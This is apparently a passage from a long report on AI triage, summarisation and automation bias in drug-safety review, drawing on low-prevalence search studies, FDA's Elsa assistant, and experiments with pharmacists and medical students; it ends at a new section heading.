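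Responsibility for the software itself is also divided. *When Silence Signals Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón, 2026), an editorial on AI that helps pharmacists check prescriptions, points out that vendors, IT departments and managers may design, update and maintain such a tool, while medication safety staff answer for the results without being able to see or control how it changes. The editorial is conceptual and contains no data, but a drug company that buys its case-processing software from a vendor is in much the same position as those staff.

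### Why people miss rare targets

Even assessors who keep checking face the low prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Hollands (2024), in *A Behavioural Perspective of Visual Search and the Low Prevalence Effect*, recounts the 2005 experiment that brought the effect wide attention. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

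*Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008) investigated the causes in four experiments. In the more difficult task, people searched for a rotated T among rotated Ls while a camera tracked their eyes. A T was present on either 50% or 2% of trials. People who missed the T without looking at it had presumably given up too early. Those who looked at it and kept searching had presumably failed to recognise it, and those who looked at it and immediately answered "no" might have pressed the wrong key out of habit. Most of the extra misses at 2% came from people who gave up before their eyes reached the T.

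People made a different kind of error in an easier task, where a T was always present and they had to say whether it was upright or upside down. When one orientation appeared on only 2% of trials, they often mistook it for the common one. Hollands explains that correct answers took longer for the rare orientation than for the common one. A habitual keypress that people sometimes stopped in time would produce that pattern, but quick guessing would not.

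Both errors have plausible counterparts in drug safety. An assessor can stop reading a case narrative before it mentions a herbal remedy, or, after accepting dozens of cases that morning, click "accept" out of habit even though she has noticed something odd. An undo button might help her reverse the habitual click, but it wouldn't help her catch information she never read.

Eye-tracking can't always show whether someone noticed a target, because people sometimes notice one without looking directly at it. Hollands also describes later experiments in which people looked straight at rare targets and still failed to identify 12% to 34% of them. A log showing that an assessor opened the original report is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

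Wolfe and a colleague later explained the effect with two thresholds, one for how much evidence people need before calling an item a target and one for how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. This usually works well because most of the time there is nothing to find.

A reviewer's attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T. The T appeared on 10% of trials for one group and on 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially in the 10% group, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for much of the increase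 in misses when targets were rare.

Their result needs some caution because participants reported on their attention after answering. Someone who had just found the T may have been readier to say they had been concentrating. Consistent with that, rarity was clearly linked to mind wandering only on trials that contained a target. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

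### From the laboratory to trained reviewers

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested specialists who read mammograms. According to Hollands, they added 100 cases, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a clinic where about three in 1,000 patients had cancer. The cases were added over nine months. Six of the clinic's 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases they saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic and raised more false alarms in the laboratory. The two settings also differed in other ways, such as interruptions and the knowledge of being tested, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists airport screeners and drivers watching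 for road hazards among the groups that show the effect.

Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Hollands, however, cites a study in which 14 radiologists read 1,632 chest images at five levels of prevalence, from 2% to 28%, and their ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones did not change appreciably. A later meta-analysis of 37 experiments reconciles most of these results. Rarity had little effect on how well people distinguished targets from other things, but it made them demand more evidence before saying "yes". A competence test that measures only whether an assessor can tell a suspicious report from a harmless one could therefore miss this shift.

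In some earlier experiments, people became more willing to call ambiguous items targets as real targets grew rarer, the opposite of the usual effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that how rarity affects people's judgments depends on feedback about their answers. Assessors seldom learn whether they closed a case correctly, so results from experiments with feedback may not apply to them. The rarity of real problems might even make them too suspicious and lead them to pass on weak signals.

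But Dewis and colleagues found more misses without giving feedback, and the mammogram readers missed more cancers in ordinary clinical work. Misses seem the more likely danger for assessors too, though all of these experiments used pictures or simple displays. Judging from a four-page narrative whether a drug explains what happened takes reasoning that searching for the letter T does not.

If the effect does carry over, it would matter for assessors, because what they look for is rare. In 2025, EMA staff validated only about 3% of the potential signals they reviewed. In the trial in which GPT-4 filled in case-report fields, about 3.5% of the fields needed correcting. Both rates are close to the 2% used in Rich and colleagues' rare condition. If a better model halved the number of wrong fields, only 1.7% would contain errors, and a person checking them would probably find those errors harder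 to catch.

Telling people to concentrate doesn't seem to solve this. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* notes that we have little voluntary control over the effect, even when we know that the rare target matters. In the seven-part study that tried to find a remedy, forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help either. Only inserting short bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. This method is similar to the planted test errors that some organisations use.

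The effect can also distort tests of AI tools. CIOMS advises developers that they may need to enrich test sets with rare events, such as real signals and duplicates, because an ordinary sample would contain too few to measure performance. This makes sense for software whose output doesn't depend on how common the events are. But if assessors take part in the test, they will probably catch more errors than they would in daily work. Researchers in a grant project listed on Grantome are testing whether low prevalence partly explains why AI tools have been less effective in use than theory predicts.

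### Counting what both the AI and the human miss

Suppose 100 case reports in a batch contain a real problem that deserves investigation. The AI flags 95 and misses five. How many of those five escape the human as well depends on how the reviewer treats cases without a flag:

| Treatment of unflagged cases | Chance that the human misses what the AI missed | Problems that both miss |
|---|---|---|
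| The reviewer reads them independently and catches 80% | 20% | 1 |
| The reviewer's detection falls to 30% | 70% | 3.5 |
| Nobody reads them | 100% | 5 |

The general rule is:

joint misses = AI misses × the chance that the human misses what the AI missed

The share of problems that get past both the AI and the reviewer depends on how often the reviewer misses the problems the AI missed. That rate is probably higher than the reviewer's overall miss rate, because reviewers read unflagged cases less closely and probably find many of the same cases difficult as the AI does. A vague narrative in a patient's own words, for example, can be hard for both to interpret. If the AI misses 5% of problems and the reviewer misses 20% overall, multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but only if the reviewer does as well on the AI's failures as on everything else. If even a careful reviewer catches only half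 of the problems the AI missed, 2.5% of all problems get past both.

The drop to 30% is invented, but it is close to the 27% that players of the baggage game achieved on the rarest items. The problems the AI misses would also be very rare. Suppose the 100 problems are spread among 10,000 reports, and the AI flags 95 of them along with 900 harmless reports. The other 9,005 reports would contain five problems, a rate of about 0.06%.

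A more accurate tool can therefore lead to more missed cases overall. Suppose an upgrade cuts the AI's misses from five to two, but reviewers respond by reading unflagged cases less carefully, so that they catch only 30% of the AI's misses instead of 80%. The number of cases missed by both the AI and the reviewers rises from 1 to 1.4. If reviewers were already catching only 30% before the upgrade, that number falls from 3.5 to 1.4. An organisation therefore needs to measure how well its staff review unflagged cases before and after the upgrade, as well as the new version's accuracy.

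The rule leaves out real problems that the AI flags and the human rejects. About nine in ten of the 995 flagged reports in the example are harmless, and a reviewer who gets used to dismissing them may dismiss some real problems too. If she wrongly rejects one in ten of the 95 real problems, she misses 9.5, nearly twice as many as the AI missed.

Similarly, the number of false alarms that get past the reviewer is the number the AI raises multiplied by the chance that the reviewer accepts each one. If reviewers accept 5% of the 900 harmless reports, 45 go further, and if they accept 20%, 180 do. Reviewers may accept more false alarms when the tool's flags are nearly always right. In an experiment that Hollands describes, volunteers searched luggage images for targets. They raised false alarms on 18% of target-free trials when half of all trials contained a target, and on 58% when 98% did.

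### Volumes, deadlines and staffing

These problems would matter less if assessors had plenty of time. CIOMS notes that case reports increase as more products are approved and more patients take them, and that strict reporting rules add to the strain on case processing. FDA receives roughly 8,000 new reports every day. Assuming ten minutes per report, reading them all would occupy about 178 people full-time, not counting the time needed to investigate signals.

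The time savings estimated in the GPT-4 trial imply that a case took about 51 minutes by hand and 31 minutes with the tool. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, one person could then process about 14 cases instead of about nine. If the company assigns the extra cases, that person is responsible for roughly 1,000 fields a day, about 35 of them wrong. If it keeps the workload at about nine cases, each person gains almost three hours a day. Some of that time could go into source review, which would give the company a much better chance of catching the software's errors.

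Deadlines, such as FDA's 45 days for triage and the PRAC rapporteur's 30 days, push organisations towards the first choice. These limits stop possible harms from waiting indefinitely. But managers can see an overdue case the next morning, whereas an overlooked sentence in a narrative may never be noticed, so staff under pressure will usually prioritise the work that is measured.

AI use at FDA has also grown quickly, while the arrangements for supervising it remain unsettled. Bilodeau cites a Bipartisan Policy Center study finding that the number of AI uses the agency reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. The commissioner who promoted the expansion has since left, as have the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. Their departures leave doubt about who would decide that a tool's errors had become too frequent, or that its reviewers had too little time. They don't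 show that assessors are overworked, since none of the three officials reviewed case reports.

### When silence looks like reassurance

Triage software saves the most time when people don't review its low-priority cases. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that this changes how people judge safety. A pharmacist may take the absence of a software alert as confirmation that a prescription is correct. This habit grows stronger because most prescriptions pass without an alert every day.

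In pharmacovigilance, a missing flag means only that a report's score stayed below a threshold. The software may have correctly assessed the report as routine, but it may also have misread a date, filed the reaction under the wrong term, or had no comparable cases to learn from, which is likely with a new drug. These reports can look the same on the assessor's screen.

A model's reliability can also decline without anyone noticing. As prescribing habits, patient groups and documentation styles change, a model trained on older data may gradually get worse at recognising problems. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues warn that clinicians' trust can keep growing during this decline, because most cases still pass without incident. The same could happen if patients began using a new slang term for a symptom, or if a company changed the layout of its reports.

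Organisations may even record the problem as a success if they treat a fall in the number of alerts as better safety. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite reviews in which improvements of this kind often did not reliably reduce harm. The share of signals that software dismissed in the galcanezumab study could also be mistaken for evidence of better safety.

In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, assessors usually guard against missed problems by reading a sample of the unflagged reports. Suppose they read a random 10% of the 9,005 unflagged reports, five of which describe real problems. The sample has a 59% chance of missing all five. If it does include one, the assessor still has to recognise it among about 900 harmless reports. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the remaining reports are safe, though repeated samples can reveal a tool that has started to fail badly.

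### The case for speed

Supporters of triage reply, with good reason, that delay injures patients too and that assessors often can't read every report carefully. Suppose 2,000 people a week start a drug that seriously injures one in 1,000 of them. For each week the warning report waits in a backlog, about two more people are injured. If software brings the report to an assessor ten weeks earlier, and the regulator then acts ten weeks earlier, about 20 people avoid harm.

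Unaided reviewers also miss many problems. A person who reads all 10,000 reports and catches 80% of the problems misses 20 of the 100, four times as many as the AI in the example. Reviewers who only have time to read half of the reports, in the order they arrive, would find about 40. If they read only the 995 flagged reports and again recognise 80% of the real problems, they find 76 while reading about a fifth as many reports. So reading only the flagged reports can protect patients much better than relying on an unaided team with a backlog. The neural network that improved detection of allergic reactions while reducing manual review suggests that such gains are possible outside invented examples.

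However, the comparison depends on how the misses are distributed. A backlog leaves reports unread more or less at random. If assessors read half of everything, they will see about 15 of the 30 liver reports on the blood-pressure tablet, which is probably enough for someone to notice the pattern. A triage tool tends to repeat the same mistake on similar cases. If it gives all 30 reports a low priority because the patients wrote only that they had turned yellow, assessors who read only flagged cases will see none of them.

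The team in the example could deal with this without hiring anyone. It has time to read 5,000 reports, and only 995 are flagged. If it also reads 4,005 unflagged reports chosen at random, it will cover about 44% of the unflagged reports and see about 13 of the 30 liver reports. It can do so only if managers don't fill the saved hours with more cases.

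## How opaque scores and generated summaries hide errors

Extra reading time helps only if an assessor can tell from the screen that something is wrong. The assessor can't see the reasons behind a bare score or what the model left out of a summary. Even a tool that displays its reasons and sources may have been trained on undisclosed data, or may run on a different model from the one the organisation tested.

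### What an assessor would need to see

Suppose a triage program gives a liver report a priority of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score may be low because the patient's blood tests were nearly normal, which is relevant, or because a patient rather than a doctor wrote the report, which has little to do with the drug. To find a mistake of the second kind, the assessor would need to know which facts raised or lowered the score and what the score would be if one of them were different.

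Changing one fact at a time can expose errors that a doctor reading a single recommendation would have no reason to suspect. *Rethinking drug safety signal detection and causality assessment* (Chhikara and Hammad, 2025) describes a study that gave nine AI models standardised emergency cases and varied only the patient's social background. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health referrals for patients labelled as Black or homeless.

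To check a summary, the assessor needs the original narrative, or at least a fixed list of the essential facts for judging causality, with "not stated" entered for any that the report leaves out. Links from each summary sentence to its source would help her catch invented statements but not notice omitted facts.

When a model's training data are undisclosed, assessors can miss errors that no single report would reveal. Chhikara and Hammad cite a review in which more than half of the databases behind clinical AI models came from the United States or China. They also note that a model can perform well overall while missing problems in groups with little data. For example, severe skin reactions linked to the gene variant HLA-B*1502 are much more common in East Asian patients. If a model learned from few such patients, it might rank their reports too low. The assessor would need test results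 for each patient group. They would also need a record of which model version produced each output, because an update can change the result for the same report.

### A summary that loses two facts

In this invented case, a doctor reports liver injury in a 58-year-old man who took the blood-pressure tablet. The narrative contains eight relevant facts:

- He took his first tablet on 10 March.
- His skin turned yellow on 22 March.
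- Blood tests showed acute liver injury.
- Tests for viral hepatitis were negative.
- The doctor stopped the tablet on 23 March.
- He recovered within five weeks.
- He had felt sick and passed dark urine since 8 March.
- On 5 March he had finished an antibiotic whose label lists liver injury.

A language model turns this into three sentences: "The man developed jaundice 12 days after starting the tablet. Tests showed acute liver injury and no viral hepatitis. He recovered within five weeks of stopping the tablet."

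Every sentence is true. The assessor sees plausible timing, recovery after the drug was stopped and no other likely cause, so she rates the case "probable". The two missing facts would have changed her rating:

| What the assessor knows | Reasonable rating | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | Probable | The timing fits and no other cause is apparent |
| The summary and the antibiotic | Possible | Another drug could explain the injury |
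| The summary and the early symptoms | Unlikely | The illness seems to have begun before the first tablet |
| The full narrative | Unlikely | The illness came first, and the antibiotic could explain it |

The early symptoms matter most, unless the assessor has reason to think they came from a separate illness. The antibiotic also weakens the evidence from his recovery, because he had recently stopped both drugs.

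The report's structured fields may not reveal what a summary leaves out. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), an account of FDA's experience with AI, notes that such details typically appear in the narrative. If the summary mentions no other drug, the patient may have taken none, the doctor may not have reported one, or the model may have omitted it. The assessor would ask the doctor for more information in the second case and read the narrative in the third, but can't tell from the summary which case applies.

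Testers can measure two error rates. The invention rate is the share of statements in the summary that the source does not support. The omission rate is the share of relevant facts in the source that the summary leaves out. This summary has an invention rate of 0% and an omission rate of 25%, because two of the eight relevant facts are missing. A developer who reported only the invention rate could call the summary error-free. Omissions are harder to count, since someone first has to decide which facts are relevant.

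If the model regularly drops early symptoms, several weak cases will look strong, and the assessor will count them all as support for the signal. A summary could also hide a real harm by leaving out evidence against the drug. If the man had been well until 20 March and had taken no antibiotic, a summary that left out his recovery could have made a good case against the tablet look weak.

### How often generated text is wrong

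One of the few measured figures from drug safety work comes from the GPT-4 form-filling trial, in which about 3.5% of data points needed correcting. Even a low error rate per data point can affect many cases, because a causality rating depends on several facts. If a rating depended on ten facts, each with an independent 3.5% chance of being wrong, about 30% of cases would contain at least one error that could affect the rating. The true share would be lower if errors clustered in a few difficult reports, and it could be higher for free-text summaries, where the model has no template listing what to look for.

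Older chatbots did far worse in tests. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) collects several of these tests. When GPT-3.5 answered radiology questions, only 13.7% of its references were both real and relevant. In a test with 284 questions from physicians, reviewers judged 39.4% of its answers completely accurate and 8.3% completely inaccurate. In another, 12 physicians reviewed how GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 answered 66 clinical scenarios. For about a third of each model's answers, at least one physician flagged the answer as potentially harmful.

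These rates are not a reliable guide to current summarising tools. The models tested are several generations old and answered from what they had learned in training, whereas a summarising tool works from a source text. The tests also mainly measured wrong answers, so they give little indication of how often a model would omit an antibiotic from a case narrative.

Schwartz and colleagues' review also reports that when researchers tested GPT-3.5 on real infectious disease cases, even its correct advice often came with misrepresented evidence. An assessor who agrees with a model's conclusion therefore still has to check the supporting facts, particularly if she copies them into the record as grounds for her decision.

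### Elsa, FDA's own assistant

FDA gave all its staff a language model called Elsa in June 2025. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) listed summarising adverse events for drug safety profiles among Elsa's purposes. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, relayed launch remarks that included one reviewer's claim that a job of two to three days now took six minutes. A reviewer can save that much time only by not going back through most of the material.

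Two days after the launch, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that some staff found Elsa accurate and helpful while others had received wrong answers. In July, CNN spoke to six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo, three described useful work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said Elsa invented studies. One employee told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable" (Engadget, *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*, 2025). Another said the extra vigilance wasted a lot of time, Futurism reported. The news outlet NOTUS separately reported citations to studies that did not exist, according to a summary by EHN.

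Marty Makary, FDA's commissioner at the time, told CNN he had not heard those specific concerns and stressed that staff used Elsa voluntarily. HHS said CNN had taken FDA's information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. According to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*, Jeremy Walsh, then FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem.

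The staff accounts are credible, since independent reporters heard similar complaints and Walsh did not deny them. But they come from a handful of mostly anonymous people and include no error rate. The complaints also concern research citations and questions about company filings, not summaries of side-effect reports. A reviewer can expose an invented study by searching for it, but she would have nothing to search for if Elsa left the antibiotic out of the 58-year-old man's summary.

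Athni reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that FDA has since replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. The 2025 complaints, and any good experiences staff had with Elsa then, are therefore a poor guide to how it performs now. Outsiders can't easily follow such changes. Axios reported that Elsa ran on Amazon's cloud at launch, but Athni says the original version ran on Google's. In its May 2026 announcement of Elsa 4.0, FDA named Google's cloud but not the underlying model.

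With Elsa 4.0, FDA also began connecting the assistant to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Staff previously had to upload documents themselves, so they knew which ones Elsa was using. Now they can ask a question and Elsa finds the records. Because Elsa can also convert scanned documents into searchable text, reviewers may find relevant reports they would otherwise have missed. But they now need to know which records the search returned and whether it left any out. Athni warns that an error in retrieval or synthesis can spread through the review process instead of staying within one query.

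FDA officials described some safeguards at a 2026 conference, according to the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. Elsa's developers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents before the model writes its answer. They also use a standard connection between models and databases that keeps an audit trail. FDA has a framework called REN Bench for testing model outputs against its own data. An audit trail helps a reviewer trace a statement to its source, but it won't list relevant reports that the search missed.

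Steven Musser, a senior official in FDA's food programme, warned at the same conference that answers can vary from one query to the next. He also said that AI might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for which studies were better. Similarly, a drug safety summary might count 30 liver reports without mentioning that only three had enough detail to assess. Asking the same question twice would be an easy way to check for unstable answers, but it would not reveal a fact that the model omitted both times.

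FDA says human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and the use of outputs, but its announcement does not explain how they do this or how much time they get. Reviewers can check a model's source documents and the text it produces, but not the process in between in the same way, because the most advanced language models have billions of parameters and, as Schwartz and colleagues note, no meaningful explanation in human terms. Athni points out that HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them, which shows how quickly the agency can lose people who do the checking. He also worries that reviewers who work less with the original evidence will gradually become worse at spotting errors.

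After its AI leaders left, FDA began to settle who is responsible for its AI. BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming* reported that the agency had created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI for Jared Seehafer. In November, Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) noted that FDA had set up two councils, one for external policy and one for internal operations. Staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" in reviews, inspections and investigations. This limits the software's formal role, but rating a case from a faulty AI summary would still count as assistive use.

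### What InfoViP shows the reviewer

FDA has also tried building explanations into its tools. Its InfoViP display, which reviewers use to inspect groups of duplicate reports, highlights the features behind a classification. Ball and colleagues, most of whom work at FDA, report that the agency's reviewers accepted help with duplicates from this kind of software but were sceptical about software that judged causality.

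The developers designed the duplicate-detection algorithm to use the same features that reviewers already compared by hand, and they showed on screen which features had led the software to link two reports. If it had linked two reports of liver injury in women by age, dates and wording, a reviewer could check those details and decide whether both reports described the same person. Reviewers said the tool saved time and found some duplicates they would have missed. One added that people still had to screen the matches.

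Causality was much harder to explain. Reviewers said the tool didn't give enough explanation, didn't fit how they worked and didn't allow for knowledge from outside the report. They also couldn't compare the software's reasoning with a standard, because there was no agreed method for judging causality. Ball and colleagues point out that reviewers would have to validate uncertain predictions, which would use up much of the time the software saves.

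The example display that CIOMS reproduces focuses on features that contribute positively to the classification, which may be a weakness. If a causality tool did the same for the 58-year-old man, it might highlight his jaundice, the 12-day interval and his recovery, which all make "probable" look right. A more useful screen would give equal space to the facts that count against the classification, starting with the dark urine on 8 March.

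### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

FDA's experience shows that a clear explanation can make reviewers more willing to use a tool, but not that it helps them catch the tool's mistakes. The evidence is comments from voluntary surveys and feedback sessions, which didn't measure how many wrong matches reviewers rejected with and without the highlighted features.

An invented trial shows why the difference matters. Suppose reviewers see 100 AI verdicts, of which 90 are right and ten are wrong, first without explanations and then, on a comparable set, with them:

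| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 72 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct decisions by reviewers | 77 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

Explanations raise the share of correct decisions from 77% to 89%, and reviewers would probably say they liked them, but reviewers also accept two more wrong verdicts. A trial therefore has to include wrong outputs on purpose and report the results for those outputs separately. This also applies to trials of confidence displays, which researchers have tested on pharmacists.

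Schwartz and colleagues documented an explanation that made bad advice more convincing. They asked GPT-3.5 for a treatment plan for a patient with HIV and a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was to start HIV drugs within two weeks, although a randomised trial had found that doing so increased deaths. GPT-4 approved the plan when asked to check it. When the researchers asked for references, GPT-4 cited World Health Organization guidelines, but these strongly recommend against early treatment. It changed its answer only after the researchers brought up the trial, which a non-specialist would have been unlikely to do.

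That is one exchange with old models, so it can't show how often this happens. But it shows that a language model's stated reasons can be as false as its answer and that a second model may repeat the mistake, so a reference helps only if the reader opens it.

Explanations of a numerical model's predictions can also make a false signal seem credible. Methods called SHAP and LIME estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. *Beyond black boxes* (Ferreira-da-Silva, Cruz-Correia and Ribeiro, 2025) gives the example of a bleeding case in a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The explanation might attribute the flag to the patient's age and use of an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Both are known risk factors for bleeding, so the explanation sounds right, but it could be an after-the-fact justification for a false signal if the data were biased or the model badly specified. An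 assessor who recognises both risk factors may not investigate further.

### Explanation or validation

Researchers disagree about whether people must be able to understand drug safety models, or whether it is enough that the models have proved reliable in tests. Ferreira-da-Silva and colleagues favour understandable models that also represent cause and effect. A model trained only to predict might link drug A to liver injury because many patients on drug A also take drug B, which causes the injury. If the software flags drug A without giving a reason, experts have to investigate from scratch, and much of the promised time saving disappears. Schwartz and colleagues cite experts who go further, arguing that nobody should use black-box models for high-stakes decisions.

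Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues take the opposing view on health care in general. According to Ferreira-da-Silva and colleagues, Ghassemi's group calls reliance on current explanation methods a "false hope", because a heat map or a list of weights can satisfy people while the model's real logic stays hidden. The group wants rigorous validation instead. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they don't fully understand, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

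The comparison with drugs works well for duplicate detection. Reviewers can usually establish whether two reports describe the same patient, so a test can show how often the software is right, and an assessor may not need to know why it matched each pair. Causality assessments usually have no established answer to test against, so a validated model may only have learned to match experts who often disagree.

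Validation also measures a tool's average accuracy, so an assessor who knows that a tool is right 95% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right about the report in front of her. An explanation can help if it leads her to facts she can check. For example, it might state that "the patient had dark urine two days before the first dose" and show the passage from the narrative beside it. A list of weights showing that "timing" contributed 0.3 to the score gives her nothing to verify.

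The two positions overlap, since Ferreira-da-Silva and colleagues also insist on validation. They would act on an AI-generated signal only when other evidence supports it, such as a plausible mechanism, a reaction that returned when the patient took the drug again, or the same finding in independent data. They also concede that causal models can themselves become black boxes and can produce wrong results because of hidden differences between patients. One causal model, InferBERT, reached accuracies of about 78% to 95% in case studies of liver failure after painkillers and deaths linked to the opioid tramadol. These results are promising, but both harms were already well known.

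Ferreira-da-Silva and colleagues propose shared test sets of confirmed reactions and confirmed non-reactions to make such tests more informative. The design of these sets would matter because a model can score well on established reactions by recognising what is already on the label. A fairer test would use reactions that were new when the reports arrived, and give the model only the label and literature available at that time.

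## What experiments show about automation bias in expert reviewers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave safety assessors deliberately wrong AI advice on case reports or signals, so how often they follow such advice has not been measured. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who do similar work, mainly pharmacists, prescribers and doctors making diagnoses. Researchers in these studies usually know the right answer in advance, so they can give experts wrong advice and count how often they accept it.

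### The nearest evidence from drug safety

*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Reviewers read the clinical notes of 160 patients and judged whether each had developed a skin reaction to immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Their answers were compared with a specialist dermatologist's own reading. One pair of reviewers used only the notes. Another pair also saw a yes-or-no verdict from a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the passages that supported it, and could accept or change the verdict.

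| | Notes alone | With the AI verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real reactions found | 79% | 91% |
| Share of patients correctly cleared | 87% | 92% |
| Agreement between the two reviewers | 76.5% | 92.6% |

The assisted pair also outperformed the model working alone, so they presumably corrected some of its mistakes. But with only two people in each group, individual differences between the reviewers could explain the result. The researchers did not plant wrong verdicts or report accuracy separately for cases in which the model was wrong. The rise in agreement doesn't establish better accuracy either, because two reviewers who follow the same verdict will agree whether or not it is right. The time saving is also uncertain, because reviewers estimated it afterwards and the paper reports it as about half in the text but a third (10 minutes instead of 15) in a figure legend.

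Other studies in the field address different questions. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* examined how efficiently staff in a company's pharmacovigilance department documented cases. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a systematic review, describes studies that compared chatbots with specialists. In one, ChatGPT was much weaker than clinical pharmacists at recognising complex adverse reactions. Such comparisons measure the software's ability, but not how reading its answer affects a pharmacist's judgement.

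### Pharmacists and prescribers

Before handing over a prescription, a pharmacist checks that the pills in the bottle are the ones the doctor ordered. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) studied this check in an online trial, reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty US pharmacists each compared 100 pairs of pictures without help and 100 with AI advice. For half of them, the advice showed only whether the pills matched on features such as colour and imprint. The other half used what the researchers call "uncertainty-aware" AI, which also showed a chart of the model's predicted probabilities.

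The model was normally over 98% accurate, so the researchers chose pictures that made it fail more often. Of every 100 recommendations, 18 were wrong. Sixteen of those were to reject the right drug, and two were to accept the wrong one.

| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | AI without probabilities | AI with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, good advice to reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
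| Right drug, good advice to accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, bad advice to reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

When the bad advice was to accept a wrong drug, pharmacists still decided correctly 76.7% of the time without the probabilities and 83.3% with them. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty acted as a safeguard. But each pharmacist faced only two such cases, so each group made only 30 decisions, of which 23 were correct without the probabilities and 25 with them. A difference of two decisions is too small to support the conclusion. The figures on needless rejections are more reliable because they rest on 240 decisions in each group. In both groups, bad advice made pharmacists reject drugs they would otherwise have accepted.

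Overall, pharmacists still did better with AI than without it. They were right 91.3% of the time unaided, 93.1% with AI that showed probabilities and 94.2% with AI that didn't. They followed more bad advice without the probabilities, despite the higher overall accuracy. The task was unusually easy to verify because both pictures were on the screen, whereas an assessor who doubts a summary may have to read a four-page narrative or write to a doctor.

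Prescribing is closer to a drug safety reviewer's work, because both involve connecting facts about a patient with facts about a drug. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine invented patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. The students had no alerts in three scenarios, correct alerts in another three, and incorrect alerts in the last three, where the software gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

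| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them. The program also gave them access to a standard drug reference. Most students who received a wrong alert followed it anyway. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated scenarios made a significant difference, which is a little surprising because much of the theory attributes automation bias to workload.

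The participants were students, and more than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. The wrong alert about one medicine may also have distracted them from the dangerous one, so the 77.8% can't be attributed to the missing alert alone. But experienced staff make similar mistakes in ordinary practice. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of heart tracings in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

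The students' results can also be used to estimate how accurate alerts must be to do more good than harm. If the alerts are correct for a share p of patients and the error rates in the table stay the same, students miss 8.3p + 77.8(1 − p) percent of the dangerous medicines. This is lower than the unaided 49.1% if p exceeds about 41%. They leave out 5.3p + 64.3(1 − p) percent of the safe medicines, which is lower than the unaided 7.4% only if p exceeds about 96%. Alerts that were right for 80% of patients would cut the share of dangerous medicines missed from 49% to 22% but raise the share of safe medicines left out from 7% to 17%.

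The exact thresholds wouldn't hold elsewhere, partly because people change how much they rely on a tool as its accuracy changes. But the asymmetry could easily recur in drug safety. Assessors rarely raise a false signal without some prompt, so a mediocre ranking tool could lead them to miss fewer harms but raise many more false alarms.

### Doctors who receive flawed advice from a language model

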